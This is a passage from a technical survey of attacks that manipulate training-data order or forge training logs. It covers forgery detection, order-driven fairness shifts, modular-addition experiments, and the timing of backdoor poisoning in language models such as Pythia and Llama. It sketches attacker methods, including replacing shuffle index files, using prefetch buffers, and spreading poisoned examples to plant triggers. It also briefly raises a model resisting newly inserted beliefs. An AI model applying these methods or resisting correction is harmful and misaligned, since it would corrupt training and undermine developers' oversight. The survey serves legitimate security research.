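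Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these innocent errors and compared them with the forgers' errors. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, on tabular, image and text data, and repeated recorded steps ten times. At the usual 32-bit precision, the largest error on the same GPU was about 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet on MNIST it was around 10⁻⁸.

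When existing forging attacks had to replace a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest innocent rounding errors, both at 32-bit precision and with one of the two 16-bit formats. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely, innocent errors grew to as much as 6 × 10⁻⁴, but the forgeries' errors were still about 100 times as large. By this measure, an error of 10⁻⁶ on LeNet and MNIST is too large to pass as rounding.

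Replacing a single example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. The errors then ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the innocent level. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, some forgeries had errors no larger than rounding error.

The example's loss explained much of the difference. When the model already fits an example well, that example's gradient is tiny, and the forger can swap in another whose gradient is similarly tiny. Early in training, losses are high and good replacements are hard to find. A forger has to replace the example in every epoch, including the early ones, so a few good matches late in training don't help much.

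Choosing a threshold is still difficult. Moving LeNet to a different GPU raised the innocent error to 10⁻⁷, and to 10⁻⁶ when the researchers switched off the automatic choice of calculations. A verifier who accepts only errors up to 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject some honest logs, but a looser threshold would make forgery easier.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and four colleagues, took the strictest position. As Suliman and colleagues summarise it, repeating a training step with the same seeds, software and hardware should give exactly the same result, so any error points to cheating. Suliman and colleagues got zero error with the automatic choice switched off, but only on the same type of GPU. They consider the strict standard suitable for high-stakes cases but unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available.

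### Can two batches give exactly the same step?

Baluta and her colleagues looked for training steps that no other set of examples could have produced. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently on a recorded step, and all the steps sampled in its experiments met them. In a talk on the paper, Baluta presented the test as a way to resolve lawsuits by artists who claim that companies trained on their work.

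If the gradients of the individual examples in a dataset are linearly independent, two different batches of the same size can't have exactly the same average gradient. If they did, subtracting one batch's sum from the other's would give a combination of gradients with some nonzero coefficients that adds up to zero, which contradicts linear independence. Linear independence is possible in principle whenever a network has at least as many parameters as there are training examples, as most modern image classifiers do.

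Suliman and colleagues say the impossibility result covers existing attacks, which search for replacements in the remaining training data. They asked whether a forger could succeed by inventing new examples.

They proved that a clean example can't imitate a poisoned one in a fully connected network when each batch contains one example. In the first layer, the gradient on a weight equals the input value multiplied by the gradient on the unit's bias. If at least one unit has a non-zero bias gradient, dividing its weight gradients by that bias gradient recovers the input, so two different inputs can't produce the same gradient.

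Larger batches leave more freedom. Suppose each of b examples has d input values and the first layer has d₁ units. A forger can adjust all db inputs. Keeping every unit's total unchanged for every example imposes d₁b conditions and ensures that nothing changes in the later layers. Keeping the first layer's weight gradients unchanged adds d₁d more. If

db > d₁(d + b)

there are more adjustable values than conditions, and infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 100 units in the first layer, this requires a batch of at least 115 images.

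Suliman and colleagues constructed such batches for small networks, with errors of around 10⁻⁷. But their method doesn't guarantee that the altered pixels are whole numbers between 0 and 255, as in a real image file, and a verifier would reject anything else. They suspect finding a valid exact match is computationally infeasible, but haven't proved it. A data ordering attacker couldn't use invented images anyway, because the attack can only send genuine ones.

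*The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates how rare forging examples are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of the set of suitable examples shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance ε. Under an assumption about the data distribution, a random draw almost never lands in this set unless someone has engineered the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) still treats approximate forgery as a threat and proposes a protection against it. Its definition of forgery also allows the replacement batch to be larger or smaller than the original.

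A forger could also ignore the recorded steps and look for another sequence of genuine batches that leads from the same random starting parameters to the same final model. Suliman and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues tried this with data ordering attacks and found it unlikely to succeed. The forger would have to reach one particular setting of all the parameters, whereas a backdoor attacker can use any setting at which the trigger works.

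## Orders that decide which patterns and which groups are learned well

A model can keep its overall accuracy and still become much less accurate for one group of people. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper describes a hypothetical credit-scoring company that tries to achieve this by training its model on ten rich men and ten poor women first. The plan relies on the first examples having a lasting influence, which the post calls "initialisation bias". The Cambridge researchers never tested this effect, and later experiments on fairness suggest that the last examples matter more than the first.

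### Whether twenty examples can set the course

For some models, the first examples can't have a lasting effect. With the loss ½(θ − x)² from the earlier examples, each step multiplies any earlier displacement of θ by 1 − η. If η is 0.01, a displacement caused by the first examples shrinks to 37 per cent of its size after 100 steps and to about 1/23,000 after 1,000. Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, normally has a single best solution too, so a long training run on the whole dataset would remove the effect of the twenty people at the start.

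A neural network's loss has many minima, so an early update can determine which one training reaches. For example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and its gradient, θ³ − θ, is zero at θ = 0. If training starts there and the first example moves θ to 0.01, ordinary steps then carry it to 1, whereas a first move to −0.01 leads to −1. The credit-scoring attack would need a network that starts close to such a boundary, with a fair model on one side and a sexist one on the other. The thousands of later examples would also have to leave the network on the side where the first twenty put it.

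In a 2022 Pluralistic post, *Attacking machine learning training by re-ordering data*, Cory Doctorow treated this early influence as an established fact. He concluded that auditors have to rule out biased order as well as biased data, and that a model could pick up a bias from its data order by accident. But there is little evidence that the early effect is strong. The ReLU attack, which also relied on the opening examples, did little harm, and its test on handwritten digits provides little evidence about groups of people.

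### Separating the order from the initial weights

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why fairness scores vary so much between training runs of the same model. Their main task used records of 195,665 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on ten features including sex. The model was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs.

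The main measure of fairness was average odds. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 per cent of high-earning men and 70 per cent of high-earning women as high earners. It also wrongly labels 15 per cent of low-earning men and 11 per cent of low-earning women as high earners. The gaps between men and women are 10 and 4 points, so the average odds score is their average, 7. A score of zero means the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for men and women.

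Ganesh and colleagues used separate random seeds for the initial weights and the shuffles. In one set of 50 runs, they changed the initial weights but repeated the same sequence of shuffles, so epoch 150, for example, had the same data order in every run. In another 50, they kept the initial weights fixed and changed the shuffles. They then compared how the fairness score rose and fell between epochs 100 and 300.

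Two runs with the same shuffles had an average correlation of 0.94, even though the networks started from different weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different shuffles had an average correlation of 0.04. On two other tasks, predicting employment and recognising smiles in photographs, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.92 with the same shuffles and 0.01 with different ones.

The score kept jumping from one epoch to the next long after overall accuracy had settled, and training for 3,000 epochs didn't stabilize it. Predictions were most volatile for the smallest group, women earning more than $50,000. The share of these women whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group.

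### Moving accuracy between groups in one epoch

Ganesh and colleagues suspected that the most recent batches determine a model's fairness score. To test this, they took 1,000 models saved from different runs and epochs and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The scores moved closer together as the sequence got longer, and one epoch of 1,070 batches greatly reduced their spread. When the shared batches came from the end of an epoch that had left another model unusually fair, the 1,000 models moved towards that model's score. Batches from the end of an epoch that had left a model unusually unfair made them less fair.

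The researchers then built their own orders by choosing a ratio of high to low earners among the women, filling the later part of the epoch with batches in that ratio, and putting the leftover examples at the start. Suppose the training set has 300 high-earning and 600 low-earning women. For a ratio of 1 to 3, the later part can hold all 600 low earners and 200 of the high earners, and the remaining 100 high earners go first. Every example still appears exactly once, so this is batch reshuffling.

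A single such epoch shifted accuracy between groups in 50 fully trained models. Extreme ratios noticeably lowered overall accuracy, but moderate ones changed it little. Ganesh and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in graphs.

They studied two ratios more closely. A ratio of 1 to 1 made an ordinary model about as fair as established correction methods did. A ratio of 1 to 3 made it less fair while largely preserving its overall performance. The hostile order also increased unfairness in models that already used a correction. One correction gives extra weight to under-represented combinations of group and label. The other penalizes unequal error rates and limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

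The cause is probably similar to the label bias in *Game of Threads*. Batches in which too many of the women are low earners lower the network's high-income score for women, and the network could make that adjustment directly because sex was an input.

This result seems to conflict with the credit-scoring story. In the hostile order, the surplus high-earning women came first, yet the model favoured the majority over them. By the same logic, starting an epoch with poor women would leave slightly fewer of them for the end, which would push the model the other way. The comparison isn't exact, because Ganesh and colleagues manipulated models that had finished training, while the company in the story manipulates a new one.

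They measured fairness right after the chosen epoch and didn't test how long the change lasted. Since one shared epoch in an ordinary random order brought very different models close together, another such epoch would probably remove most of the change. If so, the attacker would have to control the end of training. In the 2021 experiment with a single attacked epoch, some damage remained 90 epochs later, but that damage was a loss of overall accuracy, and the network was much larger.

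A dishonest developer could exploit the same volatility without arranging any data, by training normally, saving the model after every epoch, and releasing the one with the bias they want. Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness scores from 200 epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. They proposed using a single run to measure how much fairness varies with little compute, but that run also gives a developer many models to choose from.

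Later studies confirm that chance affects groups unequally, though they don't repeat the manipulation. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that changing the seed of an image classifier affected group fairness more than changing its training settings did. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval from a single run. A seed can determine the initial weights as well as the order, so neither result isolates the effect of the order.

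Because a model's performance can vary with data order, someone who chose a harmful order could blame the results on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an experiment by Forde and colleagues in which changing the data order had a surprisingly large effect on a tumour detector's performance. It argues that blaming such errors on chance draws attention away from the people responsible.

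### Adding on a clock with 9,973 hours

Order can also affect which pattern a network uses to solve a task, and whether it finds one at all. LeDoux tested this with addition modulo 9,973, in which the count restarts from 0 at 9,973, so 9,000 + 2,000 gives 1,027. LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer on 300,000 of the about 99 million ordered pairs of numbers, or 0.3 per cent, and then tested it on a million other pairs.

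The four main runs started from the same weights and used the same training pairs (a, b) and the same settings. Only the order differed:

| Order | How LeDoux arranged the pairs | Test accuracy | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the remainder of a divided by 99, then by a; the same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed random | One random permutation, the same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
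| Fresh random | A fresh random permutation each epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer | By the correct answer; the same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would score 0.01 per cent. With fresh random permutations, the network memorised the training pairs but could answer hardly any others. When the pairs were sorted by answer, it could not even memorise them. The training set has about 30 pairs for each answer, so a batch of 256 covered only eight or nine answers, and the next batch covered different ones. These batches resemble the single-class batches that did so much damage to image classifiers.

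Surprisingly, the fixed random order worked nearly as well as the stride order and was a little more reliable, even though nobody designed it for addition. It succeeded within 700 epochs with all six seeds LeDoux tried. The stride order succeeded with five, and with the sixth the network stalled at 20 to 25 per cent. LeDoux didn't repeat the other two conditions with different seeds.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a fixed permutation harmed networks with batch normalisation. LeDoux's transformer instead uses layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, so the other examples in the batch can't distort it in that way.

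### A frequency set by the order

A network can solve modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle

2πka / 9,973

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing 9,973 means going round the circle again. A single frequency makes neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart, so a network combines several. LeDoux looked for these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves, to the weights that represent each number.

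Under the stride order, frequency 101 became the strongest by the third epoch. The spacing between successive values of a helps explain why. They are usually 99 apart, and at frequency 101 a step of 99 turns the angle by 99 × 101 / 9,973, or 1.0026 full turns. A batch contains eight or nine values of a, so at this frequency nearly all its examples have almost the same angle for a, and the next batch usually starts near that angle.

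More frequencies appeared as training continued, starting with 202, 404 and 808, each double the one before. By the end, the 14 strongest frequencies all belonged to this series. The fixed random order produced a different set, in which 2,205 was the strongest at first and 3,234 was the strongest later.

LeDoux checked the connection by changing the stride. The predicted frequency is 9,973 divided by the stride, rounded to a whole number. Short runs with strides of 50, 99 and 150 gave exactly the predicted values of 199, 101 and 66. With a stride of 99, frequency 101 ranked first for all six seeds, even though each seed changed both the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. No single training pair contains the stride, so the network must have learned this pattern from the order of the data.

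### Where the 85 per cent comes from

LeDoux also reports that order accounts for about 85 per cent of the gradient norm (the gradient's length). To measure this, LeDoux saved the network at the start of an epoch, trained it in the actual order, and averaged the gradients from all the batches. LeDoux then trained the network for an epoch in each of three random orders, restarting from the saved copy each time, and averaged those gradients too.

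Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction of this second average. The part of g along u counts as the content of the data, and everything else counts as the effect of order:

order-dependent share = ‖g − (g·u)u‖² / ‖g‖²

The formula uses squared lengths, so 85 per cent means that the order-dependent part of the gradient is about 2.4 times as long as the content part.

The average share was 83 per cent for the stride order, 84 for fixed random, 87 for fresh random and 89 for sorting by answer. The network learned nothing when the data was sorted by answer, even though that order had the highest share. LeDoux accepts that the figure includes useless noise as well as anything that helps learning. Success depended on whether the effects of order kept pointing in a useful direction from one epoch to the next.

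LeDoux describes the shares as lower bounds, but averaging only three shuffled epochs can make them too high. Suppose every epoch's gradient is the sum of a constant part with squared length 1 and an independent random part with squared length 3. The true order-dependent share is then 75 per cent, but the formula gives 87.5 per cent because the average of three epochs still contains some randomness, which tilts u away from the constant part. The reported figure for fresh random permutations is close to 87.5 per cent, so the true share there may be nearer to 75 per cent.

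LeDoux's second measurement appears to repeat the first in another form. LeDoux reports a cosine of about 0.4 between the two parts of the gradient and concludes that order carries partly independent information. But the formula makes the two parts perpendicular, so their cosine must be zero. The reported values instead match the cosine between g and u. For the stride order, this cosine is 0.41, and 1 − 0.41² gives the same 83 per cent as before.

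### How far a chosen order can steer a network

In the stride experiment, LeDoux deliberately steered training by choosing the stride, and correctly predicted which frequency the network would favour for all three strides. But the successful networks all learned correct addition. The order changed how they represented the numbers and how quickly they learned, without giving them a hidden rule or false answers. An attacker who wants a biased credit model needs to change the model's decisions, which this experiment did not demonstrate.

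The design also required knowing that the solution lies on a circle. LeDoux suggests that a fixed random order worked because any fixed arrangement of numbers on such a circle contains some useful frequencies. Credit records and photographs have no comparable structure to guarantee useful frequencies.

It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the sequence of batches. A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in a batch every epoch, while a fresh random permutation changes both the batches and their sequence. LeDoux treats the two together and leaves separating them to later work. Keeping the stride batches intact but shuffling their sequence each epoch would show whether the grouping alone is enough to produce the effect. Every run also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the effect appeared despite some noise from another source.

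With more data, the advantage was much smaller. LeDoux repeated the task with the modulus 97 and 2,500 training pairs, or 26.5 per cent of all pairs. A first comparison with a single seed found that fixed orders were about 20 per cent faster. A later one averaged five seeds and varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It gives the number of epochs each network needed to finish:

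| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Fresh random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

Fixed orders reduced the number of epochs needed by 9 per cent with the strongest weight decay and by 23 to 32 per cent with the weakest, and all the networks learned the task. The very large difference at 9,973 therefore occurred where the training pairs alone give the network very little information. It also comes from a preprint by one researcher, who took the detailed measurements from one seed per order.

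The early appearance of frequency 101 doesn't establish the credit-scoring story, because the stride order continued until the end of training. The experiment therefore can't show whether a short opening would have determined the result. Switching to fresh random permutations after the third epoch would test this directly. LeDoux proposes that each feature has a critical period while it is forming, when order influences it most. In a network that learns many features, these periods could fall at different times, so checking the order only at the start of training wouldn't be enough.

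LeDoux's main safety concern is about one model choosing the training data for another. If developers reward the first model for how well the second learns, the first might come to favour orders that speed up learning and also shape the second in unintended ways. The fixed random order shows that an order can help without being designed, at least for modular addition. But the experiment had no model choosing the data, and every successful network learned the intended function.

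## Language models and training that sees each example once

No one appears to have published an attack that harms a large language model purely by changing the order of its training data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* reports the nearest result, which concerns a small classifier of news articles. That method doesn't carry over directly, because the attacker spends the first epoch recording the data, and language models often train on most of their text only once.

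In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. This stage usually takes most of the computation. Engineers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests with suitable answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones.

### No first epoch to record

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, worked with Pythia, a family of open language models. A full Pythia pretraining run has 143,000 batches, each with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens. If every sequence in such a run is new, training ends when the first epoch does, so an attacker who waits until then is too late to affect the model.

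Large batches are a second obstacle to both reordering and gradient matching, because averages over 1,024 random examples differ from one another less than a fifth as much as averages over 32.

Shumailov and colleagues expected gradient matching to become more effective as datasets grow, because the attacker has more genuine examples to choose from. With 300 candidates per attack batch, as in their 2021 paper, searching for ten attack batches would add only about 2 per cent to the computation of a Pythia run. But random candidates as large as Pythia's batches would nearly all have similar gradients, so the attacker would need a better way to search than random sampling.

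A single pass also removes some of the likely causes of damage in earlier experiments. The attacker can't replay old batches, and a fixed order can't repeat from epoch to epoch as it did in LeDoux's work on modular addition. Language models also generally don't use batch normalisation, which is another likely cause.

### What an attacker would need instead

An attacker who has the dataset beforehand doesn't need to record it. Many pretraining datasets are public, and pretraining software commonly shuffles the data once and saves the order in an index file before the first step. The attacker could score the text with an open model, work out a harmful order and replace the file. This takes one intrusion and no access during training. But the attacker can't adjust the order as training proceeds, and the passages that are hard for an open model may differ from those that are hard for a new model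 in its first few thousand steps.

A large prefetch buffer would let the attacker reorder data during the run. At two bytes per token, 100 Pythia batches take up about 420 megabytes, which is easy to hide on a training cluster. The attacker could sort those 102,400 sequences by loss, regroup them into batches, and repeat this 1,430 times in a full run, each time with new text. It is unknown whether this would harm the model.

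Some attackers might control only the schedule that sets the mixture of data sources during training. Most practical curricula for large language models change this mixture over time and don't rank individual passages by difficulty, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who can edit the schedule could move a whole source earlier or later without touching the sampler.

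Fine-tuning is closest to the conditions of the 2021 attack. The datasets are small enough to copy, and the batches can also be small. Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 in one set of experiments. If a company fine-tunes for several epochs, the attacker can record the first one, as in the 2021 attack.

### When poisoned text arrives

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from research on ordinary poisoning, where the attacker adds harmful text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. They also tested whether the timing and density of those examples mattered.

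These tests used a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters in an attempt to plant a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. The poisoning started halfway through pretraining. Harmful examples made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch appeared at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

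Spacing the poisoned batches further apart made little difference when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. When each batch contained more poison, the model needed slightly more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. About 1,000 poisoned examples are spread across ten batches at 10 per cent density, but only two at 50 per cent.

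If this is right, an attacker who controls how documents are grouped into batches should spread the poisoned ones out, but random shuffling already does that. When 250 poisoned documents are placed at random among 143,000 batches, there is about an 80 per cent chance that no two share a batch.

To test whether the timing of the poisoning mattered, the researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. Each copy learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, however much clean text it had already seen. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number was roughly the same, though the earliest copy gave noisier results.

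The poison therefore worked at any of these points, but its effect didn't last equally well. When training continued on clean text after five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor slowly weakened. At first the model also switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so. An attacker might therefore prefer to poison a little before the end, so that the backdoor is more precise and harder to notice. Later fine-tuning is a bigger threat to the backdoor, which almost never worked after 2,000 examples that taught the model to answer German questions in English.

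The fine-tuning experiments isolate the effect of order better, because the same examples appeared in different positions. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. They placed the poisoned examples, along with an equal number of harmful requests followed by refusals, at the start or end of a single epoch of harmless data, or spread them evenly throughout it.

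| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| End | Effective with about 100 poisoned examples or more | Ineffective |
| Evenly spread | Most effective | Most effective |

Poisoned examples seen early in training gradually lose their effect as the model trains on later clean data, while those seen at the end have little effect because the learning rate has fallen. Random shuffling spreads the poison evenly, which avoids both problems for the attacker. Shuffling therefore gives no protection, and an attacker who has already added poisoned examples would gain little by also choosing their order. A defender might gain more by placing untrusted data first and trusted data last.

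Twenty poisoned examples at the start left some of the backdoor in place, but the same number at the end had no effect even with a constant learning rate, which doesn't fit this account. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the harmless fine-tuning moved the model to a point from which the harmful behaviour is harder to learn.

### How recent data leaves its mark

Fading also affects unpoisoned text. *Hubble* (2025), which involves no adversary, presents a set of open language models for research on memorisation. Six of them were trained with text of the kind that raises privacy or copyright concerns inserted at different phases of pretraining. The models could forget sensitive text that didn't appear again, so *Hubble* recommends placing such text early in training.

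No published ordering attack targets privacy, but this result suggests one that could. An attacker could hold private records back until the end of pretraining so that the model is more likely to memorize them. The low learning rate at that stage would make this harder, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that a language model's internal state also reveals how recently the model learned something. They gave 16,000 famous people made-up names and split them into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on questions and answers about one group after another, for five epochs each.

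Afterwards they asked the model what each made-up name meant and recorded its activations, the values that its units output. When they averaged these over each group and projected the averages onto a plane, the six points lay roughly on a straight line, in the order in which the model had trained on the groups. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell the first group from the last. The probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time on names it had not seen. Probes on a model that had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start were right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

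A group's position on the line mostly reflects when the model last trained on it. Training again on an earlier group moved that group to the most recent end. After 30 further epochs on all the groups in mixed order, the probe could still detect the original order, scoring about 63 per cent. If an ordering attack left a similar trace, some of it might survive a return to random shuffling.

The effect doesn't depend on repetition, which matters for pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the five epochs with a single pass over five times as many different examples about each person, and the probe did just as well. Its accuracy was much lower, about 60 per cent, for identifying when the model had seen a particular question. Mixed training removed that signal completely, but a trace of when the model learned about a person persisted.

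The researchers chose the training order themselves and did not carry out an attack. They suggest that a model might use this information to recognise and resist recently inserted beliefs, but their model could report which stage a name came from only after they fine-tuned it to do so. The same signal might help outsiders identify a model's training order.

### Moving the safety data

Sam and colleagues tested the effect of introducing safety data at different points in a full pretraining run. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests followed by refusals. In some versions, a marker also flagged harmful text. The safety data was introduced from the start, after 20 per cent of the run, after 60 per cent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that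 a filter had classified as safe.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started on the safety data after 20 or 60 per cent of the training run were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and those that never received it were the most likely. When the researchers used the special marker to steer the models away from harmful continuations during generation, starting on the safety data at the beginning of the run worked best.

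The best timing after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics is less clear, because the paper's summary favours a start at 20 to 60 per cent but the caption to the relevant graph favours 0 or 20 per cent.

The study changes the amount of safety training along with its timing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. A model that starts on the safety mixture after 20 per cent of the run trains on it for 480 billion tokens, while one that starts after 60 per cent trains on it for only 240 billion. Moving a fixed amount of safety data to different points in the run would separate timing from quantity. No adversary took part, but someone with access to the schedule could make the same kind of change, and its effect might depend on how the finished model generates text.

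### Order during safety fine-tuning

Two studies of attacks on a model's safety training tested the effect of order. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that shuffling the examples, without changing them, greatly weakened one fine-tuning attack. The attacker had chosen both the examples and their order. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines models that keep updating their weights during a conversation, and finds that the same hostile queries succeeded less often in random or reversed order. This was also true of models with frozen weights, so at least part of the effect came from the conversation rather than from training.

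The proof behind a defence can also depend on random shuffling. *GradShield* (2026) proposes a way to keep a model safe during fine-tuning, and its proof covers one epoch with one example per batch. The proof averages over all orders, assuming each example is equally likely to come at any position. An attacker who chooses the order breaks that assumption, so the proof would no longer apply, though the defence might still work.

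### Predicting the effect of an order

An attacker can't train a language model thousands of times to find a harmful data order. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to avoid this repeated training, but uses it to look for helpful orders.

They first train the model once and save its parameters θₜ before each batch. Under a new order, the model would be at some other point γₜ by then and would receive another batch B. If Γ is the update that the Adam optimiser makes, before scaling by the learning rate, then

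Γ(γₜ, B) ≈ Γ(θₜ, B) + (γₜ − θₜ)∇Γ(θₜ, B)

The right-hand side uses only the saved parameters, the batch and the current estimate of γₜ. Applying the formula step by step gives an estimate of the final model. This method resembles the two-batch expansion for plain SGD. A second version adds the next term.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a 636-million-parameter model trained in a single pass over Wikipedia articles, split into 8 to 256 batches. They kept the contents of each batch fixed and changed only the order, which makes this the closest published test to batch reordering in a language model. In the runs with eight batches, the model retained a batch better the later it came. Batches that resembled the test text also helped more when they came late.

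The researchers then used the estimates to search for a good order, and trained the model in that order to check the result. With 256 batches, a random order gave a perplexity of 1.370 and the best order found gave 1.318, an improvement of just under 4 per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The method had predicted 1.346 for that order, so its error was more than half the size of the improvement. These perplexities are far lower than a model of this size normally reaches after one pass over such text, so they may not be on the usual scale.

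An attacker could run the same search for the worst order, but would need the dataset beforehand and a saved model from every step. The method also requires calculations for every pair of saved model and batch. With T batches (143,000 for Pythia), there are T² pairs, which take roughly as much computation as T complete training runs, so the method saves computation only when comparing more than T orders.

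## What convergence theory guarantees under the worst order

One bad order shifts the parameters slightly, but training passes over the data many times, so the shifts could build up. Optimisation researchers have proved how far they can build up when an adversary picks the order of every epoch. For simple losses, the error stays bounded and shrinks with the learning rate. Neural networks mostly don't meet the conditions of these theorems.

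### Repeating the same order

Take the two losses from before, A = ½(θ − 1)² and B = 2(θ + 1)². Their average is lowest at θ = −0.6. A step on A turns θ into (1 − η)θ + η, and a step on B turns it into (1 − 4η)θ − 4η. If training repeats the same order forever, θ settles at the value that one epoch leaves unchanged:

A then B: θ = −(3 + 4η)/(5 − 4η)

B then A: θ = −(3 − 4η)/(5 − 4η)

| Learning rate | A then B | B then A | Gap |
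|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.739 | −0.565 | 0.174 |
| 0.01 | −0.613 | −0.597 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | −0.6013 | −0.5997 | 0.0016 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The excess loss shrinks faster, because near the minimum it depends on the square of the distance from the minimum. With A first, the average loss ends 0.024 above its minimum at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0002 above it at 0.01.

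Training on A first gave the better result in the single pass from θ = 0 but gives the worse one here, so an attacker can't judge an order by its effect over one epoch.

Switching between the orders doesn't help the attacker either. At a learning rate of 0.1, an epoch turns θ into 0.54θ − 0.34 or 0.54θ − 0.26, depending on the order. Each epoch therefore shrinks the effect of all earlier choices to 54 per cent of its previous size, and any mixture of the two orders eventually keeps θ between −0.739 and −0.565.

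LeDoux says that order does not affect the final solution when the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The example shows that this is exactly true only in the limit as the learning rate approaches zero. With a fixed learning rate, some error remains under random permutations too. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) proves that a perturbed variant of SGD quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the solution when trained with random permutations.

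### Why more batches help the attacker

With only two batches, the attacker has few orders to choose from. *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (Koloskova, Doikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that works for any even number of losses. Half are ½(θ − 1)² and half are ½(θ + 1)², so the average is lowest at θ = 0.

With 1,000 such losses, an attacker could put all 500 of the first kind before all 500 of the second. A helpful order would alternate between them. The table shows how far the parameter is from 0 at the end of an epoch, after long training. For fresh random permutations, it gives the standard deviation.

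| Learning rate | Sorted | Random | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the model trained in sorted order fits the second half of the data almost perfectly, as if it had been trained on that half alone. At 0.001, its error is about 40 times that of the model trained in random order.

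The order matters because it determines how far the gradients add up before they cancel. At θ = 0, each gradient is −1 or +1, and the total over an epoch is zero in any order. Halfway through the epoch, the sorted order has a running total of −500, while a random order's is typically about 16 in either direction. The alternating order's running total never goes beyond 1. In general, the worst running total grows with N, the number of batches, and a random order's grows with √N.

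### Guarantees for every permutation

How far apart can two orders leave the model after a single epoch? Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam (2026), in *Learning to Shuffle*, assume that no batch's gradient is longer than G or changes by more than M times the distance moved. They also limit how fast the curvature can change. Starting from the same parameters, any two orders then end an epoch at most

MGη²N(N − 1) + a term of order (Nη)³

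apart. This puts a hard limit on the order-dependent term from the earlier expansion. But each step moves the parameters by at most ηG, so two runs can never end more than 2NηG apart anyway. The new limit improves on that obvious one only if ηM(N − 1) is less than 2, which means a learning rate of roughly 1/(NM) or lower.

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (Das, Schölkopf and Muehlebach) gives the guarantee aimed most directly at ordering attacks. The paper lets an adversary choose the permutation for every epoch. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows every loss, the exact solution and all of the model's past parameters, which makes it far stronger than any attacker in the 2021 experiments.

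Their theorem covers minimax problems, in which one player chooses x to lower a function F(x, y) and another chooses y to raise it. Ordinary training is the special case with no second player. The theorem requires F to curve upwards in x and downwards in y, with curvature of at least m in every direction. The losses on individual examples can have any shape, as long as their gradients change by at most M times the distance moved. The ratio κ = M/m is the condition number, which is large when the loss forms a long, narrow valley.

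For a suitable learning rate of at most m/(5NM²), the squared distance from the solution after K epochs is at most of the order of

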